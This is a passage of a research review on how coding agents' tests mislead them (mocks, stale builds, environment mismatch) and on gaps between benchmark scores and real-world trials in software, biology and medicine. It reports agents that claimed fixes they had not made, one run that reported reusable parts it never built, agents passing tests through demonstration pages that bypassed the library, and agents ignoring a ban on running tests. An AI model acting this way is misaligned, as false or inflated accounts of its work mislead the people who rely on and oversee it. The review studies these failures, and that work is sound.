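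The finding that agents skipped the user's path or checked a substitute in 75.3% of failures comes only from the setup with failure reports, where 263 of 732 runs failed. The researchers read the requests, the agent's visible actions, its edits and the test results for all 263. They gave each failure a primary label for the earliest mistake that explained the outcome, and added secondary labels for any separate problems with checking or repair. Of the 263 failures, 198 (75.3%) received the secondary label for a missing or misdirected check. The researchers reviewed the failures in a single pass and didn't report any measure of whether another reviewer would have chosen the same labels.

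The same label covers agents that ran no relevant check of the user's path and agents that ran a substitute check and got a misleading pass, so the figure doesn't show how many did each. Agents in the first group had no misleading pass, which makes the category broader than environment mismatch. Individual traces are more informative than the total.

In failed runs by Hy4-Preview, a Tencent model, an internal merge routine passed its own test while the live service kept its old behaviour. The test result was accurate for the routine, which would presumably have merged correctly in production as well. By the rule of thumb of imagining the same check in the target environment, this check was weak because the agent had tested only a part when the request concerned the whole service.

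The mismatch is clearer in some of DeepSeek V4 Flash's failed runs. The agent tested a component that it had registered with the program only in its test, while users would get the default one. The result would probably have changed if the agent had tested the default set-up.

In a run on 1Panel, a control panel for servers, Qwen 3.8 Flash wrote an endpoint (an address where the running service answers requests) that relied on a validator, which is code that checks incoming requests. Only the server's full start-up routine created the validator, so the endpoint failed when called directly through the router, the component that passes each request to the right code. A check on a fully started server would have missed this failure. After one failure report, the agent moved the validation into the endpoint's own code, and the repair lasted to the end of the task.

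That run was unusual. Agents were told about observed failures in 733 stages and fully repaired only 113 of those stages (15.4%) within two attempts. Telling an agent that the user's path is broken gives it much of the information a proper check would have, and this usually wasn't enough. The missing check may therefore have caused some of the 198 failures, but in others the agent might have been unable to fix the fault even if it had run the right check. Experiments that change the available check can separate these cases, but a trace can't, because it records only what the agent did.

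The review also left out the 469 runs that succeeded, some of which may have reached the right answer without a proper check. If 20% of the successful runs lacked one, runs without a proper check would have failed 68% of the time, compared with 15% for the others, and a missing check would be a strong warning sign. If 75% of the successful runs lacked one too, both groups would have failed 36% of the time, and a missing check would not help predict failure. The first case is probably closer to the truth, since a proper check should catch at least some faults, but only a review of the successful runs could confirm this.

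### Mocks and CI failures in public repositories

Benchmark tasks are a selected sample, so they don't show how often agents make these errors in ordinary work. Public repositories are closer to ordinary work, but they usually preserve the agent's finished changes without the commands it ran.

Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, examined more than 1.2 million commits, or saved sets of changes, that programmers and agents made in 2,168 repositories during 2025. They used author and co-author names to identify 48,563 commits by agents. Agents changed test files in 23% of their commits, compared with 13% for other authors. Among commits that changed test files, 36% of those by agents added a mock, compared with 26% of those by other authors.

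The count includes any new name in a test file that contains a word such as "mock", "stub" or "fake". A manual check of 100 commits found this method correct in 94. The count doesn't show whether any mock hid a defect, or whether a programmer would have used the real component in the same place. Agents may also work on different kinds of code from other authors. Hora and Robbes quote an anecdote from the programmer Kent Beck, who complained that a model had chosen a mock seemingly at random "even though the actual object is fine".

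CI records show how agents' changes fared on a clean machine. *Reliability of AI Bots Footprints in GitHub Actions CI/CD Workflows* (Shah, Habib and colleagues, 2026) covers 61,837 CI runs from 2,355 repositories, all started by pull requests (proposed changes) from five agents between December 2024 and July 2025. Copilot's runs succeeded 93.3% of the time and Devin's 77.4%. Claude's rate was 64.9%, but from only 37 runs. These agents are all well over a year old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

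A CI failure also doesn't always follow a local pass. The agent may have seen the same failure on its own machine and ignored it, or never run the tests. CI runs can also fail because the project has configured its server badly. Shah and colleagues didn't record what the agents ran before opening their pull requests, so their data can't be used to calculate the share of local passes that later failed in CI. That would require local and CI results for the same version of the code.

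Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, studied 8,106 fix-related pull requests from AI agents. The most common reasons that projects did not accept a pull request were failing tests and another change having already solved the problem. Failures to build or deploy the software were comparatively rare, which suggests that agents seldom submit code that can't start on another machine. This doesn't rule out subtler differences between environments, because a missing setting or an older library can also make a test fail.

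### Five types of mismatch

The cases in these studies, together with the practitioners' accounts, fall into five types according to what differed between the check and the target.

| Type | What differs | How to expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong component | The check uses a stand-in or a special set-up that users don't have | Make the request through the public command, page or address |
| Wrong machine or version | Operating system, libraries or number of processors | Repeat the check on a clean copy of the target's software |
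| Wrong data | Tables, records or files that exist in only one place | Start from a copy of the target's existing data |
| Stale process or build | An old copy of the program is still running or saved on disk | Rebuild and restart after the last edit, then check |
| Wrong account or permission | Passwords, network access or rights to change files | Use the target's account, with only the rights it has |

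The traces offer the most evidence of agents testing the wrong component, a category that includes both mocks and DeepSeek V4 Flash's registered component. Hy4-Preview's merge routine is a borderline case because, like a mock, it was not what users reach, but it was part of the real program.

The best examples of testing on the wrong machine or version come from mistakes in benchmarks' own graders. *SciCode-Verified* (2026) reports grading models' scientific programs with two collections of software, one from 2024 and one from 2025. For each of four models, seven to nine of 287 steps failed with the older collection and passed with the newer one. Most of these steps belonged to one problem, whose shared opening lines load a plotting library that the older collection lacked, so every answer to that problem failed there before it could run. The grader tried the older software first and stopped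 if the answer passed, so it could not have found answers that passed only with the older software.

The number of processors can matter too. In an earlier version of the benchmark described in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the tool that ran tests in parallel chose its number of workers automatically. It started as many as 128 for small test files and crashed with a message that no tests had run. The benchmark's developers limited it to four workers on 239 tasks. Both grader faults produced false fails, but the same differences in environment can give an agent a false pass. If an agent tests its code where the plotting library is installed, the tests will pass, but the code will fail on a customer's server that doesn't have the library.

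The clearest case of wrong data is still an anecdote, the missing database column of April 2026. Benchmarks rarely include a database full of old records, so their traces are unlikely to contain a similar case. The traces do show that agents change the data their tests rely on. The grader in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* restores altered sample files before running the hidden tests, because otherwise it might test an agent's code against data the agent had edited.

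Stale builds can be hard to notice because the source files look right. Python saves a compiled copy of each source file and normally reuses it if the source file's size and timestamp haven't changed. In one case in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, an agent temporarily set its changes aside and then restored them, which left compiled files that Python treated as current. The grader therefore loaded the original code instead of the agent's version, so even a correct fix could have failed. The benchmark now deletes compiled files before grading.

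An agent can also create this problem by editing its code after the last test. Hamdi and colleagues found this in 15 of their 249 incorrect programs. In one case, GPT-5.6 Luna passed its tests, then changed how the program updated the permanent deformation of a material, and submitted a version that calculated negative values for a total that should never be negative. Fourteen of the 15 cases came from a simple harness that accepted a submission whenever the most recent command had finished without an error, even if that command had run different code. The code changed here, not the environment, but the remedy is the same as for a stale build, which is to check the version that will be delivered.

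*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) applies this standard to agents' claims that they have verified their work. A claim counts as supported only if the agent ran a relevant check on the delivered code after its last edit, regardless of whether the code is correct. Unsupported claims appeared in 22 of 510 runs (about 4%) in one arm of the experiment and 32 of 510 (about 6%) in the other. These counts include claims based on irrelevant checks as well as outdated ones. They also rely on labels from a single AI assistant that had access to the overall results.

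None of these studies describes a mismatch of account or permission, although the personal blog post gives one anecdote, about a laptop with a stored access token. The lack of cases is weak evidence that the error is rare, because FeatureArc's agents worked offline in containers, with no outside service to log in to and no colleague's credentials to use by accident. An agent on a programmer's own laptop may have access to both.

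## Experiments that change what a coding agent can check

Several 2026 experiments gave agents the same tasks but varied which checks they could run or what they learned from those checks. Agents produced better finished work when they received reliable information from outside, but letting them run more of their own tests made little difference. Some agents also passed reliable tests without building what the user had requested.

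### Running code or only reading it

In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked whether agents fix more bugs when they can run the project's code. Three agents attempted the same 200 SWE-bench tasks under five sets of rules, for 3,000 attempts in total. The least restrictive rules let an agent run anything without limit. Under the most restrictive, the researchers instructed the agent not to run the project's tests and didn't install the software those tests needed.

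With unlimited runs, the two commercial agents fixed an average of 1.25 percentage points more of the bugs than when runs were banned, a difference chance could easily explain. Some agents ignored the ban, so the researchers also blocked the test commands for Claude Code on 100 of the tasks. It fixed 63% of them, compared with 67% when it had free access. With samples of this size, a benefit of a few points could easily go undetected. Memorisation may also have helped, since one of the models was GPT-5.2, which had reproduced a published SWE-bench fix when OpenAI tested it. But only 1% of that agent's patches were identical with and without test runs, so it probably wasn't reproducing most of them from memory.

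The small effect is most likely due to the agents' own tests. Each agent failed to fix some bugs both with and without test runs. When Claude Code tested its patch for one of these bugs, its own tests passed at least once in 81% of cases. For the Codex agent, the figure was 100%. The official tests ran in a clean copy of much the same environment, so most of these false passes probably came from the agents' choice of tests, and a more realistic machine would not have helped much.

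### Giving the agent the scoring tests

*Building to the Test* describes agents that could use much better tests than their own. Microsoft researchers asked them to rebuild a data table from Fluent UI, Microsoft's collection of interface components, in a different web framework. The result had to be a library that other programmers could use in their own applications. The original code served as the specification, and 222 browser tests compared the new table's behaviour with the original's.

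The researchers used GitHub's Copilot agent with two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and ran each three times under three conditions. In the first, the agent had no access to the 222 tests and decided for itself when the work was complete. In the second, it could run the tests and see each one's name and result, but not its code. The instructions described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". In the third, the researchers removed that warning and told the agent to finish when the tests passed and the work covered the task.

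Without access to the 222 tests, all six runs produced real but incomplete libraries, which passed between 148 and 189 of them. The agents had written their own unit tests, which exercise small pieces of code in isolation and missed much of the behaviour that depends on clicking and dragging. In one run, Claude considered trying the table in a browser, decided that its unit tests "cover the logic", and missed 33 behaviours. With access to the 222 tests, 11 of 12 runs passed 221 or all 222. In the remaining run, GPT-5.5 never used the tests, and its library passed 161.

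A browser test needs a page to open, so the agents that used the tests also built a demonstration page. The researchers audited four parts of each table: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. For each part, they checked whether the library had its own version and whether the demonstration used it. Across the 12 runs with access to the tests, this gave 48 results:

- In 28 cases, the library had a version and the demonstration used it.
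- In 12 cases, the library had a version, but the demonstration ignored it and used a separate copy.
- In 8 cases, the library had no working version, so the behaviour existed only in the demonstration.

The 20 faulty cases came from five of the six GPT-5.5 runs and two of the six Claude runs. One GPT-5.5 run put everything in a single 1,758-line file with no library, then reported that it had implemented the reusable parts.

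To confirm the audit, the researchers disabled parts of the libraries by replacing the code that updates each part's state with code that does nothing, then reran the tests for that part. In all 12 cases where the demonstration ignored the library, every test that had passed still passed. In three comparison cases where the demonstration used the library, passes fell from 29 to 17 for column resizing in one run, and from 34 to 19 and from 34 to 27 for keyboard navigation in two others. Two runs with perfect overall scores gave opposite results for column resizing, so the score could not show whether the library worked.

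The two conditions differed in more than access to the tests. None of the six runs without the tests built a demonstration, so the researchers wrote one for each and made it use the library, which gave those agents no opportunity to bypass their own libraries. It is fairer to compare whether the library contained each part at all, which it did in 23 of 24 cases without the tests and 40 of 48 with them. Agents with the tests also received a working set of example pages from the original, and the Claude runs took 65 to 221 minutes with access, compared with 17 to 27 without. The experiment shows that an agent can pass 222 sound tests without delivering the library, but it doesn't show how much of that failure the tests caused.

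Access to the tests seemed to displace the agents' own checks. Agents wrote unit tests in every run without access, but in none of the 12 runs with it. The paper doesn't regard the agents' behaviour as cheating, because they couldn't read the tests' code and a correct library would have passed. The remedy was to point the tests at the library, which anyone could have done on the same machine.

### Finding what produced a pass

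Gao took finished patches and changed the code or the tests to find out why a test had passed. The clearest case is the Django task described earlier. The Qwen agent's patch passed the official test because it flushed on every write, even though the explicit flush command still did nothing.

Gao recorded the source of each flush without changing the official test. With the Qwen patch, there were two flushes, one from each of the test's two writes. With the official fix, one flush came from the line that calls flush. The official fix also passed the stricter test that the Qwen patch had failed, in which Gao cleared the record and then called only flush.

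The official fix also produced a second flush, which Gao had not predicted. It apparently came from Python's cleanup, which flushes an output stream before disposing of it. So even with a correct fix, the official test still passes if someone deletes the line that calls flush. To make the test fail, Gao had to delete that line, bypass the ordinary writes and keep Python from disposing of the object. A write, an explicit flush or a cleanup can each satisfy the test, although the task was only about the explicit flush.

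These interventions change the test, so Gao adopts the rule that "a modified validation context is a different experiment". A result after such a change is evidence about the changed setting, and applying it to the original one requires a separate argument. The stricter test supports a conclusion about the Qwen patch because the task itself required an explicit flush to work.

A second Django task shows how the rule can limit a conclusion. An agent running Devstral, another small model, edited a function and used a name it had never imported. Django's test runner calls the same function as it starts, so it crashed before it reached either of the requested tests. The agent claimed a fix anyway. Gao then used the original function during start-up and restored the agent's version before the tests began. Both tests ran and failed, which showed that the patch had a second problem. But a pass would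 not have shown that the patch worked. Gao constructed an example in which code with a fault that occurs only during start-up passes under this arrangement, even though the program can't start normally.

Gao also searched published solutions for agents that had tested a simulation of the program. In the five cases that met the study's criteria, the agent's script passed on both the unfixed code and the official fix, while tests of the real program passed only with the official fix. Two of the five agents submitted their work after the simulation succeeded. In all five cases, running the script on the unfixed code first would have shown that it couldn't detect the bug.

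The repair experiments used two small models, with 30 billion and 24 billion parameters, in 118 attempts on 31 tasks. The faulty flush patch appeared twice, but the copies were identical, so they count as one case. Several other faulty patches failed the projects' ordinary tests, so exposing them didn't require a special investigation. Gao's cases show that a pass can come from the wrong cause, but they can't show how often this happens.

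### Telling the agent that it failed

Once an agent accepts a misleading pass, its next task may build on the error. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured the effect with 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests, drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects. In the main experiment, the agent receives each request in a new conversation and works on the code left by the earlier requests. Hidden tests grade every request. The researchers compared five settings.

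| Setting | What happens | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | The agent works through all 20 requests without learning any results | Performance when nobody checks the work |
| Agent code and human code | The next request starts from code that passed its hidden tests, written either by the agent or by the original developers | Whether agents' code is a worse base for later work |
| Silent continuation | The next request starts from a failure that nobody has mentioned | The cost of an unnoticed mistake |
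| Verified | After a failure, a message says that verification failed, and the agent gets one attempt at a repair | The value of a bare warning |
| Review | A model accepts or rejects finished work without knowing who wrote it | Whether a model could supply the warning |

A chain counted as complete if the final code passed all its hidden tests. When nobody checked their work, the ten models completed 51% of the chains on average. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 39% and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 67%. Once code had passed its tests, agents did only about one percentage point worse on their own code than on the developers'.

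After one unnoticed failure, the next request failed about 18 percentage points more often, partly because difficult requests tend to follow one another. Agents given the same requests failed 9 to 19 points less often on the developers' code than on the faulty code, which is a better estimate of the damage.

The warning gave no details, but it raised the average completion rate from 51% to 59%. Gains ranged from 1 to 22 percentage points across the ten models, and seven were too large to attribute to chance. Restarting the agent on the same code without the message did not help, so the improvement came from the information and not just from another attempt. However, the repairs also increased, by 3 to 9 percentage points, the share of chains in which an agent broke a previously passing test.

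Cuadron and Gupta also found that after a successful repair, the next request failed no more often than on verified code. This comparison is weaker because the agents presumably repaired the easier mistakes.

The warning in this experiment came from hidden tests, which most users don't have. The researchers therefore asked each of the ten models to review 2,180 implementations, half of them wrong. The models were right 53% of the time. Seven accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models were stricter, but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

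Such a review provides little information. About 26% of the requests in the unattended chains failed their own tests. Suppose a reviewer rejects 65% of wrong work and 50% of correct work, a gap as large as any model achieved. By Bayes' rule, a rejection raises the probability that the work is wrong only from 26% to about 31%. Frequent false alarms also do harm. When the researchers deliberately rejected one correct submission in ten, completion fell by at most 2 points, but rejecting half of them cancelled most of the benefit of the warnings. The strict reviewers rejected about half of correct work.

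More detailed warnings are more useful. For the two models tested on this, naming the failing tests once achieved about as much as three rounds of rejection without details. A full description of the defect can help much more. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses 212 real changes that had each introduced a defect. Eleven models completed the original task 60.7% of the time on average, but did so while avoiding the defect only 14.8% of the time. The success rate was 91.2% when the researchers described the defect.

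The paper opens with an environment mismatch that people caused. A contributor to pytest, a popular testing tool, changed how it recognises a virtual environment (a self-contained Python installation). The new method looked for a marker file that Python's standard tool creates. The change passed its tests and a review, but a fault emerged 23 days later. Conda, another common tool, didn't create that file, so pytest mistook test files inside installed packages for the user's own.

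### Changing only the environment

The experiments above removed the ability to run code, supplied new tests, or told the agent about its mistakes. None of them isolated environment mismatch with coding agents. That would require changing only the setting in which the test runs, while keeping the agent, task, instructions and test the same.

Among experiments with coding agents, *SWEeper-Bench* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to changing what the agent can check. It contains 200 web applications, each with a real bug that appears only after several steps in a browser. The agent learns which area of the application to examine but not what is wrong. The standard instructions tell it to test the application in a browser as a real user would. The researchers removed this instruction for two models but left the browser installed.

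GPT-5.6 Luna then used the browser on 2 tasks and GLM 5.3 on 6, down from all 200 for both. Instead, they read the code, ran commands and sent requests directly to the server. Luna's success rate fell from 42.0% to 39.5%, a difference of five tasks that could easily be chance. GLM's fell from 43.5% to 31.5%, which is less likely to be chance. This suggests that some of the missing checks in FeatureLoop's 75.3% figure did cause failures. But the advice probably changed what the agents tested as well as where they tested it, because using a page suggests different tests from reading its code.

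Some agents tested in the right place and still didn't fix the bug. In Focalboard, a project management tool, a board that one user shared with another never appeared in the second user's sidebar. Yao and colleagues examined the traces of four agents, all of which had reached the empty sidebar. Two fixed the bug, GPT-6 Astra moved on without comment, and Claude Opus 5 decided that the behaviour was intended because it matched the existing unit tests. Five agents fixed about 96% of the bugs when they received a full description of each one.

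In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) kept the task, model and scoring tests fixed while changing the agent's "skill", a reusable package of instructions. They found 125 cases in which an agent failed with one skill but succeeded with another or with none, and attributed 13 of these failures to environment mismatches. Because the skill led to the mismatch, these 13 cases show that instructions can create one, but they don't measure how much harm a given mismatch does.

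*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports a cleaner comparison, made with conversational agents. The same agent attempted the same 165 tasks with a user played by either one of 31 language models or one of 451 people. The simulated users gave more information at the start and objected less often when a conversation went wrong. These differences could change how often the agent succeeded, so success with simulated users did not establish that it would succeed with people.

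Gao gives a small software example in which only the program's earlier activity changes. An old version of zstd, a compression library, requested four bytes of memory the first time it decoded an empty piece of data, when it should have requested none. Once the program had warmed up, it decoded the same data without requesting any memory. The same test of the same code therefore failed after a fresh start and passed after a warm-up. The fault was already known and no agent took part, so the example demonstrates the mechanism but can't show how often it misleads agents.

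A similar experiment with agents would be fairly simple. Researchers could give every agent the same task and the same test command, but connect the command to an empty database in half of the runs and to last month's tables in the other half. They could then test every finished change on an upgraded copy of the old database. The difference in success between the two groups would measure how many failures the mismatch caused.

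## Capability scores compared with trials in real settings

Companies and governments often have to judge a new model by its benchmark scores, because nobody has yet tried it in the work they care about. In software, biology and medicine, researchers have measured similar abilities both in a convenient test and in conditions closer to real use. The convenient test usually produced the more impressive result, although some tests made models look less capable than they were. These comparisons roughly measure what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap". Only part of each gap comes from the environment, because the paired tests often also differ in their participants, tasks or standards of success.

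### Passing the tests and getting the code merged

SWE-bench Verified runs a project's tests to decide whether an agent has fixed a bug. In a real project, a maintainer also reads the change and decides whether to merge it into the official code. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three projects to review 296 changes by AI agents. The agents ran on five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5.

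The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and said they would merge only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' merge rates by 0.68, so a 34% merge rate becomes an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were still about 24 percentage points below the models' test scores, compared with about 35 points without the adjustment.

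This adjustment assumes that maintainers are as inconsistent about agents' changes as they are about people's. It may also underestimate the agents' performance, because maintainers might have approved some old changes because they recognised them.

Some changes passed the tests, but maintainers rejected them because the code was poor, broke something else, or didn't fix the bug. Running the same tests on the maintainers' machines would presumably have changed little. The main difference between the two settings is that the test setting has no reviewer, which alters the standard for success more than it alters the environment. Most of this gap therefore reflects weak tests.

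The test conditions put the agents at a disadvantage because each had a single attempt, while a human contributor normally gets a reviewer's comments and tries again. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code, and it expects that better instructions would solve many of the problems.

The data don't show whether the gap is growing. Merge rates improved 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR counted only models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

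### Developers working with and without AI

A model that can fix bugs on its own may still not save its users time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 16 developers and 246 tasks. The developers chose real tasks from large projects they had worked on for five years on average, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

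With AI, the tasks took 19% longer (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. The result surprised METR partly because leading models at the time could complete 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on their own.

Two earlier experiments with artificial tasks had found that AI sped developers up by 21% and 56%. In the second, developers wrote a basic web server and could see the tests it had to pass. That task required no knowledge of an existing project and probably resembled much of the code in the model's training data. The real projects in the trial by Becker and colleagues averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards. The developers also knew them well already, which presumably left less for AI to contribute. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of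 the slowdown and found evidence for five, so they did not identify a single decisive difference.

In August 2025, METR (2026) began a follow-up with newer tools, collecting more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had taken part before (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the 47 new developers (from 15% less to 9% more).

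METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long a task had taken.

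The same design had worked in early 2025, when developers were still willing to work without AI. By the end of the year, an experiment that took AI away for half of their tasks no longer resembled their normal work. Even a field trial can become less realistic as people's habits change.

The newer evidence is self-reported. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) asked people how much AI had changed the value of their work. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied it by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers in the trial had been.

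Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started instead from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculated that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming that each line of code was as good and concise as before. Others at METR disagree. Becker and colleagues had avoided measuring output by the amount of code because AI can write more lines to do the same job. AI probably saves experienced developers time now, but none of these sources establishes how much.

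### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Much of the concern came from written tests. For example, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions about solving laboratory problems in their own specialities.

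Two studies with similar models from mid-2025 allow a comparison of written work with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices written and programming tasks from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten novices alternated between using AI models and using only the internet, while another 47 worked under just one of these conditions. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four sets with expert results.

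The other study took place in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to use the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks that resemble stages in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers supplied equipment but no instructions. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it.

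Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and could easily have missed a real benefit. Some results also suggested that AI helped. At growing human cells, 68.8% of the participants with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group was ahead on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

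The contrast between 4.16 and 1.4 somewhat exaggerates the gap. Since 55.3% of the people without AI grew the cells, the ratio for that task would have been only 1.8 even if everyone with AI had succeeded. But very few people in either group completed the core tasks, so a large improvement was possible on those.

The difficulty of learning manual laboratory skills from text could explain the rest of the gap, but the evidence is mixed. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, which fits this explanation. But AI most clearly helped with growing cells, which depends on sterile technique and on judging the cells' health by eye. It was less useful for assembling DNA, where the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Participants with AI ordered their materials sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones.

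Of the differences between benchmarks and trials, the novice's role best fits the results of both studies. Experts write benchmark questions and include the relevant details in the correct terms, whereas novices in the laboratory had to work out what to ask and notice when an answer was wrong. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar problem outside the laboratory, where models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. Participants in the laboratory trial who used AI more were no more successful at growing cells, although more practice might help.

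The laboratory trial also differs from real use. It made the work easier by providing equipment and materials and dividing the project into separate tasks, but harder because participants could not ask other people for help or study at home. The last models added during the trial were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, in August 2025, so the result doesn't show what novices could do with the models of late 2026.

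Before the trial, experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group would complete the core tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that their estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the results and each other's forecasts.

### A model answering alone and people asking it for help

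The clearest evidence about the user's role comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine facing one of ten medical situations at home. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three AI models from 2024, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search. The researchers also gave the full descriptions of the situations directly to the models.

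| Model | Named a relevant condition when working alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right action when working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The participants who used these models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group did significantly better at naming conditions and about equally well at choosing an action.

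On average, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the full description, but in only 69% of their conversations with participants. Participants often left out important details. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, the first message contained only part of the necessary information, though in seven of those the participant added more later. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described a bleed around the brain in nearly the same words, but the model's responses advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

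The second loss occurred between the conversation and the participant's answer. The models suggested about 2.2 conditions per conversation, but only 34% of the suggestions were correct. Participants' answers were only slightly more accurate, with 38.7% of the conditions they listed being correct. A participant with no medical training had little basis for choosing among the suggestions.

The best explanation for the gap is therefore that a person had to describe the problem and interpret the reply. Tests that left this person out did not predict participants' scores. Bean and colleagues gave the models exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while participants using it scored below 20%. They also replaced the participants with simulated patients, whose results were better than those of real people and only weakly correlated with them. This fits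 the earlier comparison of customer service agents, in which simulated users were more forthcoming than real ones.

The trial still doesn't fully match the target environment, because the participants weren't ill. A frightened patient might describe symptoms less clearly, but would also know more about them than a short description can convey. The models are more than two years old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information.

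### Tests that make a model look worse

A medical test can also understate what a model can do. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, judged how urgently patients needed care. They were right 63.6% of the time under a strict answer format and 70.1% of the time when the questions and answers were more natural. GPT-5.3 Instant, which the researchers added later, improved from 72.9% to 81.5%. One strict prompt required a single-letter answer, even if the model would normally ask a question first. Patients rarely impose such a rule, so some of the errors were due to the test's instructions rather than the models' ability.

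Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, found a larger effect in τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark where an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers and has to follow the airline's written policy. They read records of 13 models' attempts and concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty. Nine had an expected answer that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

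The score was the share of tasks that a model completed on all five attempts. It averaged 20.8% on the full benchmark and 40.0% on the 25 sound tasks, which implies an average of 1.6% on the faulty ones. Removing the faulty tasks was bound to raise the average somewhat, because the researchers had begun by looking for tasks that almost every agent failed. But they then checked every task by hand, and a separate review by Amazon researchers reached the same verdict on 41 of the 50.

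Only some of these faults are environment mismatches. If the test database contains the wrong date for a flight, an agent can fail even though it would have succeeded with the airline's real records. A test whose expected answer violates the policy is also faulty, but not because of a mismatch.

The same benchmark can also make an agent look too good. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the rules, for example by granting a refund that the policy forbids. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. Real customers might push harder or more often, so an airline that chose between them by overall score could make an expensive mistake.

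Kirgis and colleagues therefore argue that evaluators should always read the records of what agents did as well as counting successes. How an agent succeeds matters, they say, because a benchmark is supposed to predict performance elsewhere, and a shortcut that works on the test may not work anywhere else. One objection is that the records are too long for people to read and that the AI models that read them make mistakes too. The study's results partly support this objection. GPT-5 flagged 35 of the 50 tasks as faulty and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, compared with 25 in the researchers' own review, so people still had to check the results.

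Coding tests can also reject valid solutions. OpenAI explains that some are too strict because developers wrote them to check one particular change. METR's maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 SWE-bench issues and found that the tests had rejected a valid fix for only one. OpenAI found faults far more often in its audit of SWE-bench Verified, but it audited only tasks that a strong model had not solved consistently.

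Tests of hacking ability can both overstate and understate what a model could do in a real attack. The Claude Mythos Preview test used an undefended practice network, which made attacks easier. Kirgis and colleagues cite an analysis in which agents kept improving as their budgets grew to 50 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), so a test that stops sooner will understate what a patient attacker could do. Researchers also improved an agent's performance on a security test by 10% just by installing missing Python packages. Some evaluators count a model's refusals as failures, although an attacker might find a way around the refusals.

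To isolate the effect of defenders, evaluators would have to run the same model with the same budget and tools on two copies of a network, only one of which was defended.

### Testing one version of a product and using another

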